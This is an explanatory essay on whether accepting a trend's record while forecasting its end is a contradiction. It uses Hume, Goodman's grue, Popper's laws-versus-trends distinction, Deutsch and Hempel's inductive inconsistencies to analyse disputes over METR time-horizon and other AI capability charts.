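# Accepting a trend while forecasting its end: what counts as inconsistent

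## What it means to accept a trend and forecast its end

Forecasters extrapolate a trend by measuring how a quantity has changed over some years and projecting the same pattern forward. Demographers do this with birth rates, energy analysts with solar power, and AI researchers with the capabilities of AI systems. A forecaster may accept that such a trend is real and still predict that it will stop. Whether the two judgements are consistent depends on what the forecaster has accepted about the trend, and for which years.

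In May 2026 the question came up in a debate about charts of AI progress. Sceptics had been responding to such charts by saying that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) agreed, but argued that people can't infer from this when the flattening will come. Among other cases, he cited a Wharton team that forecast a slowdown, and the next AI model exceeded its forecast.

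Both sides of that argument accept the same past data, which is common in this field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about timelines from the same data, even when they agree on definitions. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and people revised it.

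In this report, a trend is a regular pattern of change in a measured quantity over a stated period, such as a constant doubling time. An extrapolation is a projection that assumes the pattern continues unchanged. A break is a lasting change in the trend's rate, up or down, that exceeds ordinary noise. A single jump does not count as a break if growth then resumes at its old pace. A dated break is a forecast that the break will come by or around a stated time.

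### Three ways of accepting a trend

The weakest way to accept a trend is to agree that the quantity did change that way over the years measured. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes this kind of claim on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it defends fitting an exponential curve to its measurements. METR says an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve (the standard sigmoid) because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a logistic looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect a slowdown next spring.

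A second way is to accept a conditional projection. If a quantity keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about 3.3 times as large in a year. This is arithmetic, and a person can accept it while doubting that the doubling will continue. Similarly, a passenger may work out that the train will arrive at noon if it keeps its present speed, and still expect to be late because of engineering works ahead.

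The third way drops the "if" and forecasts continuation outright.

A forecast that a trend will break before some date contradicts an outright forecast that it will hold until then, so nobody can consistently make both. But it is compatible with the record of the trend, which covers only earlier years, and with a conditional projection, which states what would follow if the trend held without claiming that it will.

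Accepting a trend and forecasting its end conflict only if both claims concern the same quantity, pattern and date. A forecast that growth will continue through 2027 is compatible with a forecast that it will break by 2035. A forecaster can also consistently give a trend a 70% chance of continuing and a 30% chance of breaking, because each probability implies the other.

In practice people confuse the three. Someone may draw a dashed line past the last data point on a chart as a conditional projection, and a reader may take it as a prediction. The reader then sees any forecast of a break in the trend as a rejection of the data. When the reader objects, the forecaster thinks the reader is refusing to consider limits.

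### The standards

Two judgements can be free of contradiction and still be badly made. A forecaster can meet some of the standards below while failing others.

| Standard | A forecaster fails it by |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | asserting claims that cannot all be true, such as continuation through 2028 and a break in 2027 |
| Fit with the total evidence | judging from one data series and ignoring other known facts that bear on it |
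| Probabilistic coherence | giving numbers that violate the probability axioms, such as 80% for continuation through 2028 and 40% for a break before then |
| Coherence of full belief | simply holding claims true, without probabilities, when a different set of beliefs would be at least as accurate however things turned out, and more accurate in some cases |
| Defaults for how long trends last | knowing nothing about what drives the trend, yet departing from the forecast suited to that ignorance |
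| Reasons for a dated break | naming a year without a cause that picks out that year |
| Consistency over time | expecting one's own probability to drift in a direction one can already predict |
| Consistency across questions | giving answers to related questions that do not fit together |

Coherence is a weaker requirement on full beliefs than logical consistency. For example, someone can coherently believe each of a hundred well-supported forecasts and also believe that at least one of them is wrong, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

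### A seven-year trend and three forecasters

To distinguish these standards, suppose that a quantity measured each December has doubled every year for seven years, so it now stands at 128 times its starting value. Three forecasters look at the series.

A hazard is the probability that a trend breaks in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. The hazard forecaster puts this at 10% for the coming year and for each year after it. The undated forecaster says the trend will certainly end but won't say when. The dated forecaster says it will end next year.

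All three forecasters accept the record, and all can also accept the conditional projection that three more doublings would bring the quantity to 1,024 times its starting value. They differ on the outright forecast. The hazard forecaster is 90% confident that next December's figure will be another doubling. The undated forecaster denies that the doubling will go on forever but states no view about next December. The dated forecaster denies that next December's figure will be a doubling.

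None of the three has contradicted themselves, but they have very different claims to defend. The dated forecaster needs a reason why the eighth year should differ from the first seven, and next December's data will show whether the claim was right. No finite run of data could refute the undated forecaster's claim, so it is of little use to someone planning for next year. The hazard forecaster has committed to a probability of the trend ending in each future year, and together these probabilities determine how likely the trend is to last any given number of years.

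### The two AI trends

Disputes about AI progress usually concern one of two measures. The better known is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%.

METR builds the number in steps. It takes a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear success criteria that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Then it runs each AI system on the tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. If p is the chance of success and t the length of the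 task, the original curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects how able the system is and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t = α/β. GPT-4, released in 2023, comes out at about 4 minutes.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work unattended. METR notes that the systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR puts at 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and was erratic on the rest. The human times are for people without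 much context, such as a new hire, so an experienced employee would often be faster.

The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, to estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from which questions each test-taker got right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index does not tie ability to an outside scale such as human working time. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks into one figure, but the unit means little by itself. A steady trend on the index is a constant gain in points per year, whereas in time horizons it is a constant doubling time.

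### Which trend a forecast continues

"The METR trend" can refer to several different rates. The original data gave a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, with weak evidence of faster doubling since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) split the data by year and found that the pace was increasing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger task suite, then gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. For example, a chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains using METR's results file gives about 129 days since 2023.

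| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | METR, original suite |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times | Greenblatt |
| Since 2023 | about 129 days | 7 times | Poleg |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | METR, January 2026 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different time windows and use different task suites. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also says it cannot compare growth rates between the old and new suites over the whole period, because it did not re-estimate the models from before 2023. The 89-day figure predates March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any one figure for the new speed.

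Suppose a forecaster predicts at the start of 2026 that horizons will double every seven months from then on. The best system at that time had a horizon of about five hours. In a year, that would grow to about 16 hours with seven-month doubling, 40 with four-month doubling, and about 86 with 89-day doubling. The forecaster has therefore predicted that the 2019–2025 trend will continue, but also a sharp downward break from the trend since 2024. A critic who accuses the forecaster of accepting the trend while forecasting its end must specify which trend they mean.

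Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* described how she had made her forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she was unsure whether the faster recent trend was the real one, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Her forecast was a compromise between the two trends and continued neither exactly. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, already half her year-end median. She did not take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been too low.

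The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* accepts that time horizons have lately doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and this expansion must slow once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If the slower pace turned out to be the old seven-month doubling, the slowdown would also be a return to the long-run trend.

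The choice of baseline matters just as much for claims of an upward break. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported its findings on 5 November. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, measured on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up reflects the slow baseline.

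The same data might show only a jump rather than a break in the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly released models alone could be read as showing one step up, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this reading out. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

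### Breaks in the yardstick

A trend line can also bend because of how people measure the quantity, while the thing they care about continues as before. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, show this most clearly. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that each tenfold increase in task length is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI system than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

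If a system's underlying ability rises by the same amount every quarter, its horizon can still show an upward break followed by a downward one. When the system reaches the flat band, a small gain in ability moves its 50% point all the way from 2 to 30 minutes, so the horizon grows quickly. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get harder with length again, and the horizon's growth slows.

The evidence for the flat band is good. On all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's scoring measures, the new models predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line model did. But the improvement comes largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of underlying ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points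 fell almost exactly on METR's own. METR's straight-line method may have been measuring ability all along, though METR called it a time horizon.

They warn forecasters that the roughly linear relation is not guaranteed to hold for tasks of several days or weeks, and that another flat or steep stretch there would produce an apparent acceleration or slowdown. Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmark scores can rank systems but cannot measure how much better one is than another, and that without such a measure there is no answer to whether AI is "accelerating or hitting the wall". If he is right, most claims about breaks in AI capability are claims about scores. His objection seems too strong for forecasts of a score itself, such as next year's METR horizon, which can still be checked.

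Errors in the human times can affect the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

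The task suite also limits how long a horizon METR can measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, the suite had only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When a system solves most of the suite, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% is near or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to fit the curve. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, a five-hour horizon would reach 16 hours within a year. So this suite could not have confirmed or refuted a forecast of a slowdown in the second half of 2026.

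METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

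The split between kinds of task also appears elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Even the October figure is far below what a horizon of 16 hours or more would suggest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

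The lower level is less surprising than Naam makes it sound, because METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. The widening gap would matter more, because it would mean that the trend in everyday research is slower than the trend on METR's tasks. A forecaster could then expect the trend on METR's tasks to continue and everyday research to fall short of it, without inconsistency.

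## Why evidence for a trend does not contradict a forecast that it will end

People who accuse a forecaster of contradicting herself about a trend rarely spell the accusation out. Written as an argument, it runs:

1. The evidence supports the claim that the trend will continue.
2. The forecaster accepts the evidence.
3. She forecasts that the trend will end.
4. So she contradicts herself.

The conclusion does not follow. She would contradict herself if she believed both that the trend will continue and that it will end, but according to the premises, she only accepts evidence that it will continue. The accuser must add that anyone who accepts the evidence for a claim must also accept the claim. That would be right if the evidence entailed the claim, meaning that the claim could not be false if the evidence were true, but most evidence is weaker than that. If a record makes continuation 95%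 likely, there is still a 5% chance that the trend will break, and a break would not make any figure in the record false.

Suppose a café has opened every Monday for ten years. That is excellent evidence that it will open next Monday. A neighbour who knows that the owner is closing the business on Sunday can accept this record and still expect the café to be closed on Monday. She can even agree that the record, taken by itself, supports the opposite prediction. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that people should judge by their total evidence, and hers includes the owner's plan to close.

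### What past experience can prove

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for this gap in 1748, in section IV of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, titled "Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding". He divides the objects of human reason into relations of ideas and matters of fact. "Three times five equals half of thirty" expresses a relation of ideas, which people can establish by thought alone and can't deny without contradiction. "The sun will rise tomorrow" states a matter of fact, so someone who denies it is almost certainly wrong but hasn't contradicted themselves.

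A projected trend combines a relation of ideas, that three more doublings would multiply the quantity by eight, with a claim about a matter of fact, that the quantity will double three more times.

Hume extends the point from single events to regularities. He argues that whatever a person can distinctly conceive implies no contradiction. People can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, or of trees that flourish in December and decay in May. So, he concludes, "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". Experience gives direct and certain information only about the objects and period it covered.

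The yearly series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 128 doubles seven times and then stays flat for a year. Because this series can be written down, seven doublings are consistent with a flat eighth year. This argument doesn't assume that whatever people can conceive is really possible, which some philosophers doubt.

Hume then asks whether experience could show that the future will probably resemble the past. He thinks any such argument is circular, because arguments from experience already assume that the future will resemble the past. If he is right, nobody can prove without circularity the accuser's first premise, that a record of doublings supports another doubling. But this doubt is of little use to someone forecasting a break, because it applies equally to the experience she relies on, such as past cases of companies running out of money. Hume himself thought that only "a fool or madman"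 would dispute the authority of experience, and he was asking what gives it that authority.

Someone who predicts a break in a trend can still learn from the past, because she normally suspects one regularity on the basis of others she trusts. The neighbour expects the café to stay shut because she relies on a different regularity, that closed businesses don't open on Mondays. The accuser could object by citing Hume's later remark that if people suspect that the course of nature may change and that the past may be no rule for the future, "all experience becomes ...". That objection would hold if she suspected every regularity, but normally she doesn't.

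### Records that fit more than one future

Hume's argument shows that the record of a trend is compatible with a later break in it. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the harder problem that the same record can fit a hypothesis that includes the break just as well as one that leaves it out.

Goodman began by observing that instances support some generalisations but not others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the other men there are. Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if its examined cases support it for unexamined ones, and he asked what makes some hypotheses projectible and others not.

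His example uses an invented word, *grue*. For some future time t, an object is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far have been green, and because they were examined before t, they have also been grue. They therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. For the grue hypothesis to be true, emeralds still underground at t would have to be blue already, but none would have to change colour.

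Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Goodman illustrated this with a second invented word. An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen things would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The form of the words therefore can't settle which hypothesis to project.

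In the trend version, years take the place of emeralds. Suppose the seven doublings in the earlier example ran from December 2018 to December 2025. We can compare the hypothesis that the trend continues with one that includes a break.

| December | "Doubles yearly" | "Doubles yearly until 2027, then flat" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 128 | 128 |
| 2026 | 256 | 256 |
| 2027 | 512 | 512 |
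| 2028 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 2029 | 2,048 | 512 |

Both hypotheses match all eight measurements exactly, and no measurement before December 2028 could distinguish them. A single word can also include the date. Suppose a quantity *flubles* in a given year if it doubles in that year, for years up to 2027, or stays flat in that year, for later years. Then "it flubles every year" is as short as "it doubles every year", and the quantity has flubled in all seven years measured.

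Probability theory gives the same result. Call the plain hypothesis P, the bent one B and the data D. By Bayes' theorem,

P(P | D) / P(B | D) = [P(P) / P(B)] × [P(D | P) / P(D | B)]

The last ratio compares how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Here it equals 1, so the data leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. Anyone who thinks the plain hypothesis more likely after seeing the data must already have thought so before. *Goodman's Paradox* reaches a similar result for a formal system of inductive logic, in which the competing hypotheses get the same probability however detailed the information is. It adds that exchangeability, a Bayesian assumption that the order of observations makes no difference, gives no better reason to prefer one of them.

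A forecaster who says "flat after 2027" accepts a hypothesis that fits all the data, which undermines the charge of contradiction. But the data fit a break in any other future year equally well, and they also fit "doubles until 2027, then quadruples". If fitting the record were enough to support a forecast, the record would support every possible break as well as it supports continuation, and nobody could forecast anything.

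Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate (a word or phrase that describes things) is well entrenched if people have often projected it, meaning they have used it to predict new cases. English speakers have often projected "green" and hardly ever "grue". When two hypotheses fit the record but conflict over new cases, Goodman's rule is to drop the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. Entrenchment depends on the set of things a predicate picks out, so the French word *vert* and the English word "green" share one history. New predicates can inherit entrenchment from broader ones. Nobody had projected a doubling of time horizons before METR introduced the measure, but people had long projected steady exponential growth in other measures of technology.

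The obvious objection is that entrenchment only records habits of language. If a community had always spoken of grue, "grue" would be well entrenched there, and by the same rule its members should expect emeralds to be blue after t. It is hard to see why a community's past use of words should be a guide to the colour of emeralds. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, written when few others had examined Goodman's solution, also finds it inadequate.

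Even if "green" is entrenched because predictions with it have worked, that doesn't favor it over "grue", since before t every successful prediction with "green" would have succeeded with "grue" as well. Goodman thought that Hume's demand for a guarantee could not be met, and that the remaining task was to describe which inductive inferences people accept as valid, much as logicians arrive at rules of deduction by checking them against accepted inferences and revising both. On this view, entrenchment is a reasonable tie-breaker. It gives a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the series a reason to prefer "doubles" to "flubles", but it doesn't show that someone who prefers "flubles" has contradicted herself.

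The tie-breaker should not override other knowledge either. *Goodman's Paradox*, which considers entrenchment a step in the right direction, also describes imaginary cases in which people can reasonably project "grue" rather than "green". We can construct a similar case with a sealed machine that hands out glass beads. Its maker has loaded it with green beads for this year and blue ones for next year, and has shown a buyer the loading plan. The buyer has seen only green beads come out, but should still expect blue ones in January.

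The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a test in *Grue* (1975) that explains why the beads differ from the emeralds. We shouldn't extend a property from old cases to new ones if the old cases would have lacked it without some feature that the new ones don't share. An emerald dug up last year counts as grue only because someone examined it before t. Had it stayed in the ground until after t, it would still have been green, and so not grue. The test therefore rules out extending "grue" to new emeralds but allows "green". For the beads it rules out "green", because a bead from this year's load would probably have been blue if it had come from next year's.

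Jackson's test gives people who disagree about a trend a better question to argue over: would the quantity still have doubled in 2024 under the conditions expected for 2028? If so, the forecaster should project the doubling. If it doubled in 2024 only because of something that 2028 will lack, such as room for spending to grow, then "doubles" fails the test in the same way as "grue".

### Whether a sigmoid is a bent predicate

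The sceptics whom Scott Alexander answered in May 2026 expected AI progress to follow a sigmoid. Their curve resembles "doubles until 2027, then flat" in that it fits an exponential record and then departs from it. It differs in how the bend comes about. The logistic curve follows the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

where x is the quantity, r its growth rate while it is small, and K the ceiling. No date appears in the equation. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), so it depends on how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up: 99% of r when x is a hundredth of K, half of r when x is half of K. Bacteria in a dish behave roughly like this as they run out of food. The same rule holds before and after the bend, and growth slows because a condition has changed.

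The sigmoid is also well entrenched by Goodman's standard, since biologists and market researchers have projected it for generations. So a forecast that growth will follow a sigmoid is an ordinary hypothesis. But the ceiling, K, is hard to estimate, because a series that has doubled seven times, from 1 to 128, provides almost no evidence about a ceiling that is still far off. Suppose K is 12,800, a hundred times the latest value, and the growth rate r is set so that the curve doubles each year while it is small.

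| Years from now | Pure doubling | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 12,800 |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 1 | 1.01 |
| −1 | 64 | 64.3 |
| 0 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 957 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 7,218 |

Over the whole record, the sigmoid and the pure doubling curve differ by at most about 1%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Seven years after the record ends, the sigmoid gives less than half the value of pure doubling. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the curves would diverge several years later.

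A forecaster can therefore place the bend almost anywhere by choosing K. If she knows something about the ceiling apart from the series, such as how much food is in the dish or how many customers are left to buy a product, her sigmoid is a claim about a mechanism that people can check. If she picks K so that the curve flattens in 2027, the equation supports her forecast no more than the word "flubles" would. Fitting the curve to AI data doesn't solve this problem, which is partly why METR rejects a logistic fit.

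Using an exponential also involves an assumption about the ceiling, because an exponential is the logistic equation with the ceiling, K, set to infinity. Someone who extends an exponential by one year assumes only that any ceiling is far away, which is often safe, but extending it by fifteen years requires a much stronger assumption, which usually goes unstated.

### Trends last while their conditions last

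The philosopher Karl Popper drew the distinction that fits these cases in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the idea that history follows laws that make its course predictable. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes the main passages. In Popper's account, an explanation needs both universal laws and initial conditions. When a thread breaks, one such law is that every thread of its structure breaks above a certain weight, here one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and that somebody hung two pounds on it.

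For Popper, a trend is a historical fact about one process, unlike a law, which covers every case of its kind. A trend continues only while certain conditions persist. His example is Marx's trend towards an accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories, which Popper would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as unconditional, like laws, which leads people to make "unconditional prophecies" instead of the conditional predictions of science.

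On this account, someone who accepts a trend accepts that the quantity grew and that certain laws and conditions made it grow. She can forecast the trend's end by denying that the conditions will last, without retracting anything about the past. For example, processor clock speeds rose for decades and stalled in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer get rid of the extra heat, although computing performance measured in other ways kept growing exponentially. Engineers who foresaw the heat problem had no reason to doubt the earlier speeds.

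Popper's scheme also shows where a real contradiction would lie. Suppose a forecaster holds three things:

- Time horizons grow tenfold a year whenever developers expand reinforcement learning at the present rate.
- Developers will keep expanding it at that rate through 2027.
- Time horizons will grow more slowly than tenfold in 2027.

A forecaster who predicts that a trend will end contradicts herself if she also accepts a law that the trend continues under a certain condition and grants that the condition will hold. But the record of the trend so far contains neither the law nor the future condition. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown without contradiction because it rejects the claim that the condition will hold.

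Laws and trends may not differ as sharply as Popper thought. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it only up to a limit, yet textbooks still call this Hooke's law. The useful difference may be how well people know the conditions under which a law or trend holds. Engineers have measured where springs stop obeying Hooke's law. No one has measured such a limit for AI capabilities, so neither someone who forecasts that the trend will continue nor someone who forecasts that it will end can look it up.

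Popper also claimed more than the argument needs. He held that observing one unique process cannot help us foresee its future, just as the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. That would make the record worthless for forecasting, which seems too strong. A growth process provides many years of observations, and while its conditions stay roughly the same, the earlier years help predict the next. Popper's example is a good warning about long extrapolations, but observing a caterpillar today does help predict what it will look like tomorrow.

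In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of the book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) objects to Popper's use of "historicism", a word that already referred to schools that stress the uniqueness of each culture. More seriously, he often could not tell whom Popper was arguing against. He asks who had actually maintained what Popper "is so efficiently destroying", and notes that Popper gives very few references.

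This complaint may be fair as history, but laws and trends differ whether or not anyone confused them. It applies better to the present dispute, since few people who extrapolate AI trends claim that the trends are laws, and Alexander doesn't. But the charge of contradiction requires reading the trend as unconditional, because a conditional trend doesn't rule out a break. Most critics of a forecast slowdown probably mean only that the forecaster has given no good reason to expect one.

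### Who owes an explanation

If trends depend on conditions, as Popper argued, perhaps nobody should extend one without knowing what those conditions are. The physicist David Deutsch made a similar demand in his 2009 TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*. He said that being told a statistical trend will continue, without a good account of what causes it, is being "told a wizard did it".

Deutsch calls an account good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can swap its details for others without spoiling the explanation. He contrasts a Greek myth about winter with the explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted. In the myth, the earth grows cold each year because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the gods and their motives with others and explain winter just as well. The tilt explanation implies that Australia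 has summer while Europe has winter, and if that were false, no small change to the account would save it.

Critics of fast AI timelines have quoted Deutsch against people who extrapolate the revenue growth of AI companies. His demand for explanations that are hard to vary applies just as much to the critics' own forecasts. "Growth will flatten in 2027 because everything flattens" is very easy to vary, since the same reason would fit 2029 or 2035 equally well. An analyst who expects an AI company to slow down because fast-growing software companies usually do is also extrapolating a statistical pattern. She has more cases than someone who looks at one company's revenue, but she still has to explain why this company should behave like the others.

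Taken strictly, Deutsch's demand would rule out some very good forecasts. Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years and used it to predict them, with no correct account of how the Moon moves. People expected the sun to rise long before they knew that the Earth turns. An unexplained regularity can therefore support a prediction. But the eclipse cycle had repeated many times under nearly constant conditions, whereas a growing quantity keeps passing beyond the range in which it has been measured. The further a forecaster extends a growth trend beyond that range, the more she needs to know about its causes. The record alone may be enough for a forecast over one more doubling.

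Both camps in the AI debate can offer explanations for their forecasts, so they can at least partly meet Deutsch's demand. Those who expect growth to continue can point to rising investment and to research methods that keep improving. Those who expect a slowdown can point to the share of computing budgets that reinforcement learning already takes up. They then disagree about which conditions will hold and how much each one matters, and charts of past performance can't settle that.

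### What an accuser would have to add

The accuser can make the original argument valid by adding a premise, and the kind of charge depends on which premise she adds. If the premise is that the forecaster also said outright that the trend will continue over the same period, the charge is self-contradiction. The accuser must then show that the forecaster actually predicted this, and didn't just project what would happen under certain conditions.

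A critic might instead argue that people should expect whatever their total evidence makes likely. The objection would then be that the forecaster has weighed her evidence badly, even though none of her claims conflict. That objection may be serious, because a forecaster who names the year a trend will end without giving a cause has picked one of a great many hypotheses in which the trend changes, all of which fit the record equally well.

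Accepting the record of a trend while forecasting its end is never a contradiction, because any record of past years is compatible with a break in the next one. Someone who thinks the forecast is unreasonable must show that the forecaster fails a stricter standard than logical consistency.

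## When two well-supported extrapolations cannot both hold

A forecaster can accept the record of a trend and still predict that the trend will end. If she accepts the records of two trends that cannot both continue, she must expect at least one of them to end. Carl Hempel studied the logic of such conflicts in *Inductive Inconsistencies* (1960).

*Hempel's Ambiguity* (Coffa, 1974) defines an inductive inconsistency as a pair of arguments that make contradictory conclusions highly probable, each from its own premises. In Coffa's example, Jones is both a Texan and a philosopher, most Texans are millionaires, and most philosophers are not. One argument shows that Jones is probably a millionaire and the other that he probably isn't, though all the premises could be true.

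Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, imagines a patient, John Jones, who receives penicillin for a streptococcus infection. Nearly all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. Hempel then defines a class containing every treated patient who failed to recover quickly, plus anyone whose age, height, weight, blood pressure and so on exactly match Jones's. Jones belongs to this class, and nearly everyone in it fails to recover quickly, so by the same reasoning he is almost certain not to recover quickly.

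If 950 of 1,000 earlier patients recovered quickly and nobody else shares Jones's measurements, the second class consists of Jones and the 50 patients who didn't recover quickly. At least 50 of its 51 members, or 98%, do badly, a higher rate than the 95% behind the first argument.

Hempel contrived this class, much as Goodman contrived "grue", and no doctor would rely on it. But ordinary facts can produce the same conflict. If Jones's bacteria belong to a penicillin-resistant strain, there is good reason to expect a slow recovery, even though nearly all treated patients recover quickly. Exceptionless laws can't conflict in this way. If all sodium salts turn a flame yellow, no sodium salt can belong to a class whose members never do. A rule about "nearly all" cases allows exceptions, and a second class may consist mostly of them.

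### The requirement of total evidence

Hempel began by arguing that "almost certain" describes how strongly a set of premises supports the claim that Jones will recover, although it seems to describe the recovery itself. The two arguments start from different premises, so they don't contradict each other.

Jones's doctor still has a problem, because she knows both sets of premises and has to decide which to rely on. When Hempel first noticed the difficulty in 1945, he consulted the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who replied that it came from violating the requirement of total evidence. Anyone who applies inductive logic must judge a hypothesis by all the evidence they have. They may ignore part of it only if that part makes no difference. In symbols, someone with evidence e₁ and e₂ may judge a hypothesis h from e₁ alone if

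c(h, e₁ and e₂) = c(h, e₁)

where c is the probability that the evidence gives the hypothesis. A single consistent body of evidence can't make both h and its denial highly probable, because the two probabilities add up to 1. So at least one of the arguments about Jones leaves out something relevant.

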